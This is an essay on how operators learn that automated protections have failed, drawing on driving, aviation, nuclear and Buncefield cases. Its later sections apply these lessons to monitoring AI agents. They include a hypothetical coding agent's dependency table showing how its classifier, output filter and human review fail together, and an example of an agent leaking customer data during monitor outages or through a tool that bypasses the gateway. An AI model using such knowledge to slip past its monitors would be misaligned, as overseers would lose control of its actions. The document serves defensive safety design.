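It is hard to say how many seconds of warning a driver needs. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. Designing for the average would leave many drivers too little time, and returning to normal driving performance can take 15 seconds or more. An alert that comes just before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, is too late however it is worded.

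### Showing uncertainty before a failure

If a self-driving car's confidence estimate falls gradually, the car can show the driver the decline before it has to hand over control. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues studied 59 drivers in simulated snow. One group had a seven-bar display on the instrument panel that showed how well the car could drive itself. These drivers took over faster when they had to than the group without the display, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

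*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, another simulator experiment from 2013, used a single symbol to show uncertainty. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also understood better that the system could fail, yet rated their trust in it higher. The two results on trust look contradictory, but neither higher nor lower trust is good in itself. The aim is for drivers to trust the car when it is reliable and watch it closely when it isn't. Heesen's *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, a study of 50 participants at the German Aerospace Center, looked at something closer to this. It found that uncertainty information gave drivers a more accurate understanding of the system than conventional alarms did, and adjusted their trust.

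The displayed confidence has to be accurate, though. In an experiment with 20 drivers, Lee and Pitts (*Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*) found that people made more correct takeover decisions when the displayed confidence matched the car's real reliability. A safety layer that computes its confidence from a bad sensor could keep showing high confidence until the car crashes.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied failures that the car itself doesn't detect. In the study, 48 drivers used a simulator with a display projected onto the view ahead. One version drew boxes around everything the car had detected, another drew the car's planned path, and a third did both. When the car missed a pedestrian, no alarm sounded, but an attentive driver could see that the box was missing or that the path ran through the pedestrian.

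Showing what the car had detected improved the drivers' awareness most, while showing the planned path did more for their trust. Better awareness went with better takeovers. An advantage of this approach is that the safety layer doesn't have to detect its own error. However, the driver has to be looking. The experiment was also small, with 48 drivers divided among four displays (including one with no extra information) and two lighting conditions, or about six people per combination.

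*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator study with 64 participants, found that an interface with explanations did not significantly reduce takeover time. An explanation may still help the driver choose the right action, but it takes time to read.

### False alarms and graded warnings

An early warning relies on weaker evidence than a late one, so more of its alarms will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car loses the use of its camera 20 times in 1,000 hours of driving. An early warning precedes 19 of these losses but also comes 200 times when no loss follows, so only about 1 warning in 12 is correct. A later warning that catches the same 19 losses with 5 false alarms is correct about four times out of five, but it leaves the driver less time.

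In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, the car sometimes drifted out of its lane after announcing that its confidence had fallen. When the notifications were unreliable signs that drivers needed to take over, and drivers couldn't see a reason for the drift, fewer of them took over before it began, and some responded later. Yet drivers judged the notifications useful and acceptable under all conditions, so approval ratings are a poor guide to whether an alert works.

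A graded warning reduces this problem by requiring little of the driver at first. A false alarm that makes the driver glance once does less harm than one that makes them stop what they are doing.

| Stage | When | What the driver gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | A spare sensor has failed, or confidence is falling | A quiet symbol and the reason, with no action needed |
| Warning | The car will probably have to hand over soon | A chime and a request to watch the road |
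| Command | The car can't continue | A spoken instruction, vibration and a countdown |

*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared graded takeover requests with single-step ones. In a simulator, 32 participants had to take over before leaving a motorway. With the graded requests, they looked at the road sooner, took over faster and reported less mental workload. The benefit was especially large for drivers who did nothing until the final command, so the earlier stages seem to have prepared even drivers who didn't act on them. However, graded requests usually start earlier, so some of the gain may come from the extra notice.

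*Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) tested a preparatory alert before the takeover request in an online simulation with 60 participants. With the alert, people felt better prepared and better understood the reason for the request. These results are mainly ratings, and the study can't show that anyone would have steered better.

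The motorway exits were scheduled, but a stone can smash a camera at any moment. The car should then go straight to the command, because working through the earlier stages would waste time. A designer who has the choice should use graded warnings for slow degradation and a single step for sudden loss.

### Alarms that people do not hear

A busy operator can miss even a well-timed alert. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues have studied inattentional deafness, in which people don't notice an audible sound because they are absorbed in another task. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 28 light-aircraft pilots each flew two simulated landings in which an alarm sounded, one of them with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. All 28 noticed the alarm in the landing without windshear, but 11 (39%) didn't report it or react appropriately in the landing with windshear.

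With so few pilots, the true figure could be from about 24% to 58%, but even the lower end is worrying. Familiarity seems to help, since only three of the 11 had flown the easier landing first and heard the alarm there. Operators should therefore hear the real alert during training, in conditions like those in which they will need it.

Pilots in simulators know they are safe, so they may not behave as they would in the air. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test in real flight. Thirteen pilots and student pilots flew a light aircraft while an instructor gave them difficult tasks, such as a simulated engine failure. They also had to press a button whenever they heard one of two short chirps. On average they responded to 62% of these alarms, with individuals ranging from 35% to 84%.

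The real miss rate for cockpit alarms is probably lower than the rate in this experiment, because the chirps lasted a tenth of a second and had nothing to do with the flight, and the researchers excluded five people for reasons that included missing too few alarms. Still, the experiment shows that inattentional deafness also occurs outside simulators.

Pilots missed 38% of the alarms, and the misses came during more vigorous manoeuvring. A pilot would be just as busy two seconds later, so repeating the alarm then would leave more misses than the 15% or so expected if misses were independent. The safety layer should keep the alert visible, repeat it over a longer period and treat it as received only when the operator responds. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the fallback should start without them, as in cars that follow UN Regulation 157.

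### Feedback through the control stick

Touch is another way to reach a pilot whose eyes and ears are busy. In older aircraft, cables connected the controls to the control surfaces, so pilots could feel some of what was happening. Most fly-by-wire sticks don't provide this feedback. Van Baelen and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, tested three ways of conveying the flight envelope through the stick of a simulated A320.

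The first design gave a tick when the aircraft left the safe region, shook the stick at low speed and made it stiffer near a limit. In some situations it also moved the stick's neutral position towards the required correction. Eleven Airbus pilots flew through windshear and icing with and without this design. The design made no significant difference to their performance, safety margins or workload, although the pilots thought it improved their awareness.

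The second design used only vibrations that let the pilot feel which way to move the stick. Pilots did no better on first use but learned the task faster. The third design used a force to push the stick away from the limits. It made flying safer from the first use, but performance dropped as soon as the researchers removed the force. Van Baelen and colleagues suggest using the vibrations in training and the force in operation.

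Dependence on the third design is a serious problem when the safety layer is degraded. Generating the force requires valid measurements of angle of attack, airspeed and load factor, so a sensor failure could remove it just when the pilot has to stay within the limits without help. The stick would then feel the same as it does in safe flight. The safety layer should use a distinct vibration to signal that the guidance has been lost.

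Warnings that pilots feel through the controls can also be based on false readings. On both 737 MAX accident flights, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A stick that pushed the pilot away from a false limit would be worse, and designers would have to restrict its force as strictly as they now restrict MCAS.

### One bad sensor, several alerts

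The sensor that set off the stick shaker on the MAX flights also triggered messages about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, while MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew of the Lion Air jet's previous flight worked through three checklists. According to *Busy and confused?*, research shows that a high mental load and a large number of different alert sounds can each impair people's response to alarms, and the MAX crews had both.

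Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots received none of the other alerts and faced few of the distractions that the fault would have caused.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it wanted the FAA to

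- make Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could trigger whenever they assume that pilots will respond promptly and correctly,
- develop better methods for checking such assumptions,
- set design standards for tools that make failure messages clearer and show which matter most, and then require these tools on airliners.

The NTSB emphasizes the highest-priority action, which is sensible because the right action is often clearer than the cause. For example, a crew with unreliable airspeed should fly a known pitch and thrust whether ice or insects have blocked the probes. The safety layer can therefore lead with an action that is safe under every plausible cause and put the likely cause underneath.

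When a system combines six messages into one alert because a single bad sensor would explain them, it may also hide a second, unrelated fault. It should suppress only the messages that the first fault would produce, and operators should still be able to view them. For example, a "left angle-of-attack sensor unreliable" alert should not suppress an engine fire warning.

### What simulators cannot show

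Most of these experiments are too small to detect rare failures. If a better alert halved the share of takeovers that end badly, from 2% to 1%, an experiment would need about 2,300 drivers in each group, each taking over once, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The simulator and online studies described here had between 11 and 64 participants. They can show that people react a second sooner, but it is an assumption that faster reactions lead to fewer crashes.

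A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that no effect exists. Eleven pilots each flew with and without the stick feedback, and a typical statistical test with so few pilots would reliably detect only a large improvement. Van Baelen and colleagues cite the small number of pilots as one probable reason their first result was inconclusive.

Simulator participants may also meet several failures in an hour, whereas a driver on the road may go years without one and hear hundreds of false alerts in the meantime. An afternoon's study therefore can't show how many drivers would eventually stop looking at the symbol or switch the alert off. Manufacturers could find out by recording each alert in cars on the road, along with the driver's response and whether the problem was real.

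### One supervisor for many agents or vehicles

None of these experiments tested a person responsible for dozens of AI agents or robotaxis, so we can only infer how the results apply there. The arithmetic of false alarms carries over most directly. In the earlier example, one car gave an early warning every four or five hours, which a driver could probably tolerate. A supervisor of 100 such cars would get one about every three minutes, but would get the later warning only two or three times an hour. A fleet system should therefore probably collect early warnings in a summary and interrupt the supervisor only for cases that need a decision.

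The lesson from the MAX also seems to apply. If one classifier outage affects 40 agents, the supervisor should get a single alert, because 40 alerts could overwhelm them, as requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers during the power cut. The alert should show how many agents can continue with harmless work, how many have a blocked action waiting, and when the first deadline falls.

AI safety layers compensate silently too. A gate may retry a failed check until it gets a verdict, or switch to a backup classifier, while the supervisor sees only approvals. If the share of checks that need a retry rises from 1% to 20% within an hour, the gate should report this before it fails altogether. A language model could now provide the running commentary that Norman found lacking in autopilots, though its comments could just as easily become constant and unwelcome.

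For errors that the monitor can't detect, the closest equivalent of Wang and colleagues' boxes would be to show what the monitor read. If a note showed that a classifier had checked a command against a summary of the conversation, without the user's original instructions, a supervisor might notice that "don't push" was missing from the summary. It is unclear whether people would keep reading such notes after seeing many of them.

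Agents and vehicles differ most in how long they can wait. A blocked deployment can usually stay blocked while the supervisor reads a full explanation, so the alert can be longer and calmer than one for a driver. A robotaxi on a motorway has only seconds. A remote supervisor who must first find it among 100 vehicles and understand its surroundings is unlikely to help in time, so the car should start to slow down before anyone answers.

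## How can operators keep track of which protections are still active?

An alert reaches whoever is on duty when a protection fails. A supervisor who takes over six hours later won't have seen it, nor will an engineer who logs in the next morning to approve a deployment. Both need a standing record of which protections are working now, and it must be correct even if someone forgets to update it.

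### Blank displays

The simplest record shows only faults. Airliner cockpits mostly work this way. When everything is normal, the warning panels are dark, so a single lit warning stands out. But a dark panel can also mean the indicator has failed. At one US nuclear plant, an operator mistyped a command into the computer behind the control room's alarm panels. The computer stopped updating the panels while it waited for more input, and nobody noticed for 90 minutes.

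The value of a blank display depends on the chance $w$ that the indicator would light up if there were a fault. If a fault is present with probability $p$, and false alarms are rare, the probability after a look at the blank display is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{blank}) = \frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$, the probability of a fault before checking the display, is 1 in 1,000. If the indicator works 99% of the time, a blank display lowers the probability to about 1 in 100,000. If it works 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 1 in 1,250, so checking the display hardly helps.

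### The alert that most 737 MAX aircraft lacked

The Boeing 737 MAX was meant to have an indicator of roughly the second kind, an AOA DISAGREE alert that would appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Business Jet Traveler notes that Boeing had certified the alert as a standard feature. However, it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. According to House Transportation Committee Democrats' *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, more than 80% of the aircraft lacked a working alert.

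Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and decided to wait nearly three years to fix it, while continuing to build aircraft with the inoperative alert. It did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots until after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. Boeing had drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it, according to The Daily Herald's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max*. DeFazio and Larsen, two leaders of the House Transportation Committee, wrote in a letter citing the committee's final report that the aircraft with the inoperative alert violated the design the FAA had approved.

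A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had agreed to the delay. The FAA's acting head later wrote that its safety rules didn't require such an alert. That is a fair argument for leaving the alert out of a new design, but a poor one for leaving in an alert that doesn't work. Pilots who believe they have the alert will take a blank display to mean that the sensors agree, while those who know they don't have it know to compare the sensors some other way.

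Indonesian investigators counted the missing alert among the factors in the Lion Air crash. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS. But it would probably have appeared on the jet's previous flight, when one sensor was already misaligned, and given mechanics a direct reason to check that sensor overnight. Feeding two different angles into the system and checking for the alert would have exposed the fault on any affected aircraft.

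### Malfunction lamps in cars

Drivers usually keep track of a car's protections through one warning lamp per system. FMVSS 127, a US rule that NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The braking system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including those caused solely by an obstructed sensor, and light a lamp when it finds one. The lamp must also come on if the system reduces its own performance below what the rule requires. A car that can no longer brake automatically for pedestrians because of mud on its camera must therefore light the lamp, even if no part is broken.

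The requirement ties the lamp to what the protection can still do, which is what a driver needs to know. But the lamp stays dark if the car fails to recognise the obstruction, as NHTSA suspects happened in the Tesla crashes. Cars also light their warning lamps briefly at startup so that drivers can spot a failed one, but this doesn't test the software that decides when to light them.

NHTSA gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The industry's main trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so the date may not hold.

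### How nuclear plants show a bypassed system

Staff at a nuclear plant regularly take safety equipment out of service for tests and repairs. Operators need to know which equipment is out because the rest may be all they have in an accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, closed valves kept emergency feedwater out of the steam generators for the first eight minutes. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, afterwards required "automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems".

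The engineering standard IEEE 603 contains the matching design requirement, and the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.47 describes how to meet it. Schwencer (1984), in *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, explained the guide to the company building the River Bend plant in Louisiana. The indication that a system is bypassed or inoperable must be automatic if staff expect to disable the system more than once a year, including for planned tests. For rarer cases, an operator may switch on the indicator by hand.

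The NRC insisted on automation because people are bad at keeping status boards up to date. Workers at US plants had been taking the wrong systems out of service, or putting back ones that didn't work, at what the NRC called an excessive rate. This happened even though the rules already required a second person to verify the status of safety equipment.

The indication also has to show whether the safety system as a whole can do its job. Lights for individual valves and pumps aren't enough, because an operator would have to work that out from them. If the plant has two or more redundant sets of equipment, each set needs its own indication.

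River Bend's design fell short when one system depended on another. Its emergency diesel generators needed cooling water from a standby water system. If staff bypassed part of that system, operators got no automatic indication that the generator relying on it was affected, so they could think the generator was ready. The same bypass affected the heat exchangers for shutdown cooling and the coolers in the emergency pump rooms. The NRC wanted the loss of cooling water to be indicated for every safety system that needed it.

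The company objected that the normal water supply might still be available. The NRC replied that operators can't rely on it, because the plant's accident analysis assumes that outside power is lost and doesn't count on ordinary equipment working. But it agreed that the display should distinguish an inoperable system from a degraded one that works only with ordinary equipment. The company also offered to have operators light some spare lamps by hand when the water system's alarm came on. The NRC thought the lamps were a good idea but wanted them to light automatically, which would need little rewiring.

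Criteria attached to the letter call for a way to find out how removing any component would affect each safety system. It must cover components without sensors, such as hand-operated valves, whose status someone has to enter. The criteria also let the plant keep component details off the main display until an operator asks for them, so a positive record doesn't require showing every component's status at once.

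The indicator must not create a hazard. NRC's *Information Systems Important to Safety* (2016) requires that a failure in the indication equipment cannot credibly disable or bypass a protection.

The guide is still in use. The NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010) announced a revision, and its later *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* identified no issues with it. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), which supports the adoption of the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, lists the guide as related guidance.

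### Buncefield, December 2005

The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, shows what can happen without a record like this. COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by the British regulators, describes how Tank 912 overflowed with petrol on 11 December 2005. The tank appeared to have plenty of protection:

| Protection | What it was meant to do | Actual state |
| --- | --- | --- |
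| Three alarms on the tank gauge | Sound one after another as the level rose | Could not sound, because all three used the same stuck gauge |
| Independent high-level switch | Sound an alarm and close the pipeline valves | Inoperable |
| Stop button on the control screen | Close the tank valves | Never connected |

The gauge stuck at 3.05 am, while the tank was still filling. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37 and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6.01. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people.

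The high-level switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position after each test. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. Nobody had explained its purpose to them or to the depot. Each periodic test could therefore leave the switch disabled while making everyone more confident in it.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and at other times called the contractor. The defect log didn't show the pattern, and the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck. The switch was inoperable, so each device's fault made the depot more dependent on the other device, but management never looked at the two faults together.

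Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when a reading stayed still during filling. Petrol was flowing in at about 550 cubic metres an hour for most of that time, which fills 1.5% of a 6,000-cubic-metre tank every ten minutes. An alarm after ten minutes without movement would have left more than two hours to stop the flow. (A steady level isn't always a fault, because a tank can fill from a pipeline while lorries empty it. The supervisors couldn't see this pipeline's flow rate, so they would have had to phone another terminal to check.)

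### A dependency table for an AI agent

River Bend's water system and Buncefield's gauge each supported several protections. An AI agent's safety layers can also share inputs, and a table shows where they do.

A hypothetical company's coding agent has five protections. A sandbox limits which files and servers the agent can reach, a classifier checks its actions, and an output filter checks text that leaves the company. A person has to approve any action the classifier flags, and a log records everything. All tool calls are supposed to pass through one gateway. The classifier and the output filter use the same small checking model, which is separate from the model that runs the agent.

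| Protection | What it needs | If the checking model is down | If a new tool skips the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Isolation settings on the host computer | Works | Works |
| Action classifier | Gateway, checking model | No verdicts | Never sees the tool's calls |
| Output filter | Checking model | No verdicts | Works |
| Human approval | Classifier's flags, login service, a reviewer on duty | Reviewer gets no requests | Reviewer gets no requests about the tool |
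| Logging | Gateway, log storage | Works | No entries for the tool |

If the classifier goes down, only the sandbox and the log still work, and the log can't prevent anything. Little harm can follow if the company has told the agent to stop when the classifier gives no verdict. If the agent carries on, the sandbox is the only remaining barrier.

The loss of human approval is the easiest to miss, because the reviewer is still at a desk, the login still works, and the queue is empty, as it would be on a quiet night. But the reviewer depends on the classifier, which depends on the checking model, much as River Bend's generator depended on the water system.

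The case in the last column is worse in one respect. A developer has connected a tool by a shorter route, but nothing has broken, so every component still shows as healthy.

Simply counting layers hides all this. Suppose the agent tries to send customer data to an outsider through a channel that the sandbox allows. The classifier and the output filter each miss 10% of such attempts. If they fail independently, both miss 1%. Now suppose the checking model is down 2% of the time and both protections fail open. The share that gets through is

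$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1^2 \approx 3\%$$

Two thirds of the leaks now happen during outages. If each protection had its own model, with independent outages of 2%, the share would be

$$(0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1)^2 \approx 1.4\%$$

A second model therefore halves the leaks, even though neither check has improved. The human reviewer doesn't reduce them, because an attempt that the classifier misses never reaches the reviewer. In this design, the reviewer's main role is to approve good actions that the classifier flagged by mistake.

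A handmade table of which protections depend on which inputs soon goes out of date, so the company should generate as much of it as possible from the software's actual configuration. It should also switch off one input at a time in a test environment and compare the protections that stop with those the table lists for that input.

### Heartbeats and periodic tests

A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If the classifier sends one every 10 seconds and the record changes the classifier's status to "unknown" after three missed signals, a crash shows up in about half a minute.

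But a heartbeat shows only that the program is running. Cloudflare's old proxy could have sent normal heartbeats while it scored every visitor as a bot. A more useful heartbeat would include the time of the classifier's last verdict and its results on the latest known-bad and known-good inputs.

The interval between tests limits how long a silent failure can last. If a protection fails silently at a rate $\lambda$ and the team tests it every $T$ hours, then on average it is out of action without anyone knowing for a fraction of the time

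$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a failure falls, on average, halfway between two tests. For a protection that fails once in 1,000 hours, daily tests give 1.2% and hourly tests give 0.05%.

Testing can't detect every failure. In guidance on applying IEEE 603, the NRC (2007) requires designers to consider any undetectable failure alongside any other single failure, in effect assuming that the undetectable one has already happened. An AI developer could apply the same rule to a filter's blind spots. If nobody has tested the filter in Swahili, the developer should assume that it doesn't work in Swahili and then analyze what happens if the classifier fails as well.

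The NRC also wants tests to reproduce the protection's real task as closely as practical. If staff test a system in sections, the sections must overlap, or a fault between them could go undetected. The last step should confirm that the protection is back in service. When equipment has a manual indicator, Schwencer suggests a functional test before the equipment returns to use. Such a test could have caught the unsecured lever at Buncefield.

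### Bypasses, handovers and logs

A bypass can easily stay in place after the good reason for it has gone. Staff at Buncefield knew by the first week of April 2004 that Tank 912's old high-level switch wasn't working, but the tank stayed in use without a new one until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had no such switch for at least nine months. If bypasses had expired after seven days, somebody would have had to renew Tank 912's about a dozen times, and would probably have asked why the new switch was taking so long.

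Instrumentation Tools, a trade site, quotes a process-safety standard that requires every bypass to be logged, authorised and indicated. The log should also give the reason for each bypass, what replaces the protection in the meantime, and an expiry date. If staff bypassed a working protection for a test, it can switch back on by itself at expiry, and Chevron's bypass standard mentions designs that do this after a time delay. If the protection is broken, switching it back on could cause false interventions, so the permission to run without it should expire instead.

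Some bypasses should end when conditions change rather than on a set date. Reactor operators may block certain protections that would otherwise act needlessly, for example during startup. IEEE 603 requires the system to remove such a bypass automatically, and the NRC's guidance gives the operator no role in removing it.

The record also has to distinguish a bypassed sensor from a failed one. Suppose a reactor shuts down when two of four sensors detect danger. If the computer detects that one sensor has failed, it normally counts that sensor as a vote to shut down, so only one other sensor needs to detect danger. If an operator has bypassed the sensor, the computer ignores it, and two of the other three must detect danger. An operator who confuses the two will misjudge how close the plant is to a needless shutdown.

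Supervisors also have to pass this information on at shift changes. At Buncefield, they tried to allow 15 minutes for the handover, which was unpaid. The handover form covered only one of the three pipelines and recorded the situation at the end of the shift, not what had gone wrong during it. There is evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank on the night of the explosion. For AI agents, the outgoing supervisor should go through the live record with the incoming one, including every bypass, every protection whose status is unknown and every blocked action still waiting. Copying these into a separate note would reintroduce the errors of the manual status board.

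The log also has to show which outputs went unchecked, so each entry should record the version of the check and any "no verdict" result. Suppose an agent takes 40,000 actions in a day, 300 of them while the classifier is down. If those 300 are logged as "no verdict", the team can send only them to the classifier once it recovers, instead of rechecking all 40,000 or leaving the 300 unchecked.

The log can't show calls that bypass the gateway, so the team should compare it with a record that someone else keeps. If the cloud provider lists 5,210 changes under the agent's account and the agent's log lists 5,200, ten changes bypassed the gateway.

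### What Claude Code shows its users

Claude Code provides several parts of such a record. Its status bar shows the current permission mode, a status command shows whether Anthropic's server is set to review the session's actions, and another screen lists recently blocked actions. Anthropic also describes an end-to-end check of which model is reviewing commands, in which the user has the agent fetch a harmless web page and then searches the debug log for the classifier's request.

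The status bar shows that auto mode is on, but this doesn't prove that the classifier is giving verdicts, just as the name of a control law in a cockpit doesn't prove that its protections work. In some cases where the classifier gives no verdict, the blocked action doesn't appear in the list of recent blocks, so a supervisor who relied on that list would miss it.

Claude Code also has a setting that removes one of the last prompts before a destructive delete command, in a mode that already skips most checks. The program prints a line at startup when the setting is on, but Anthropic warns that "a missing line doesn't mean the prompt is on", because an application built on Claude Code may not display that output. The setting has no expiry date, so it can stay in a user's startup file for months.

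One product's documentation can't show what other AI developers do. These features also mostly report on one protection at a time, so a team that wants the kind of display the NRC demanded at River Bend would have to build it from its own dependency table.
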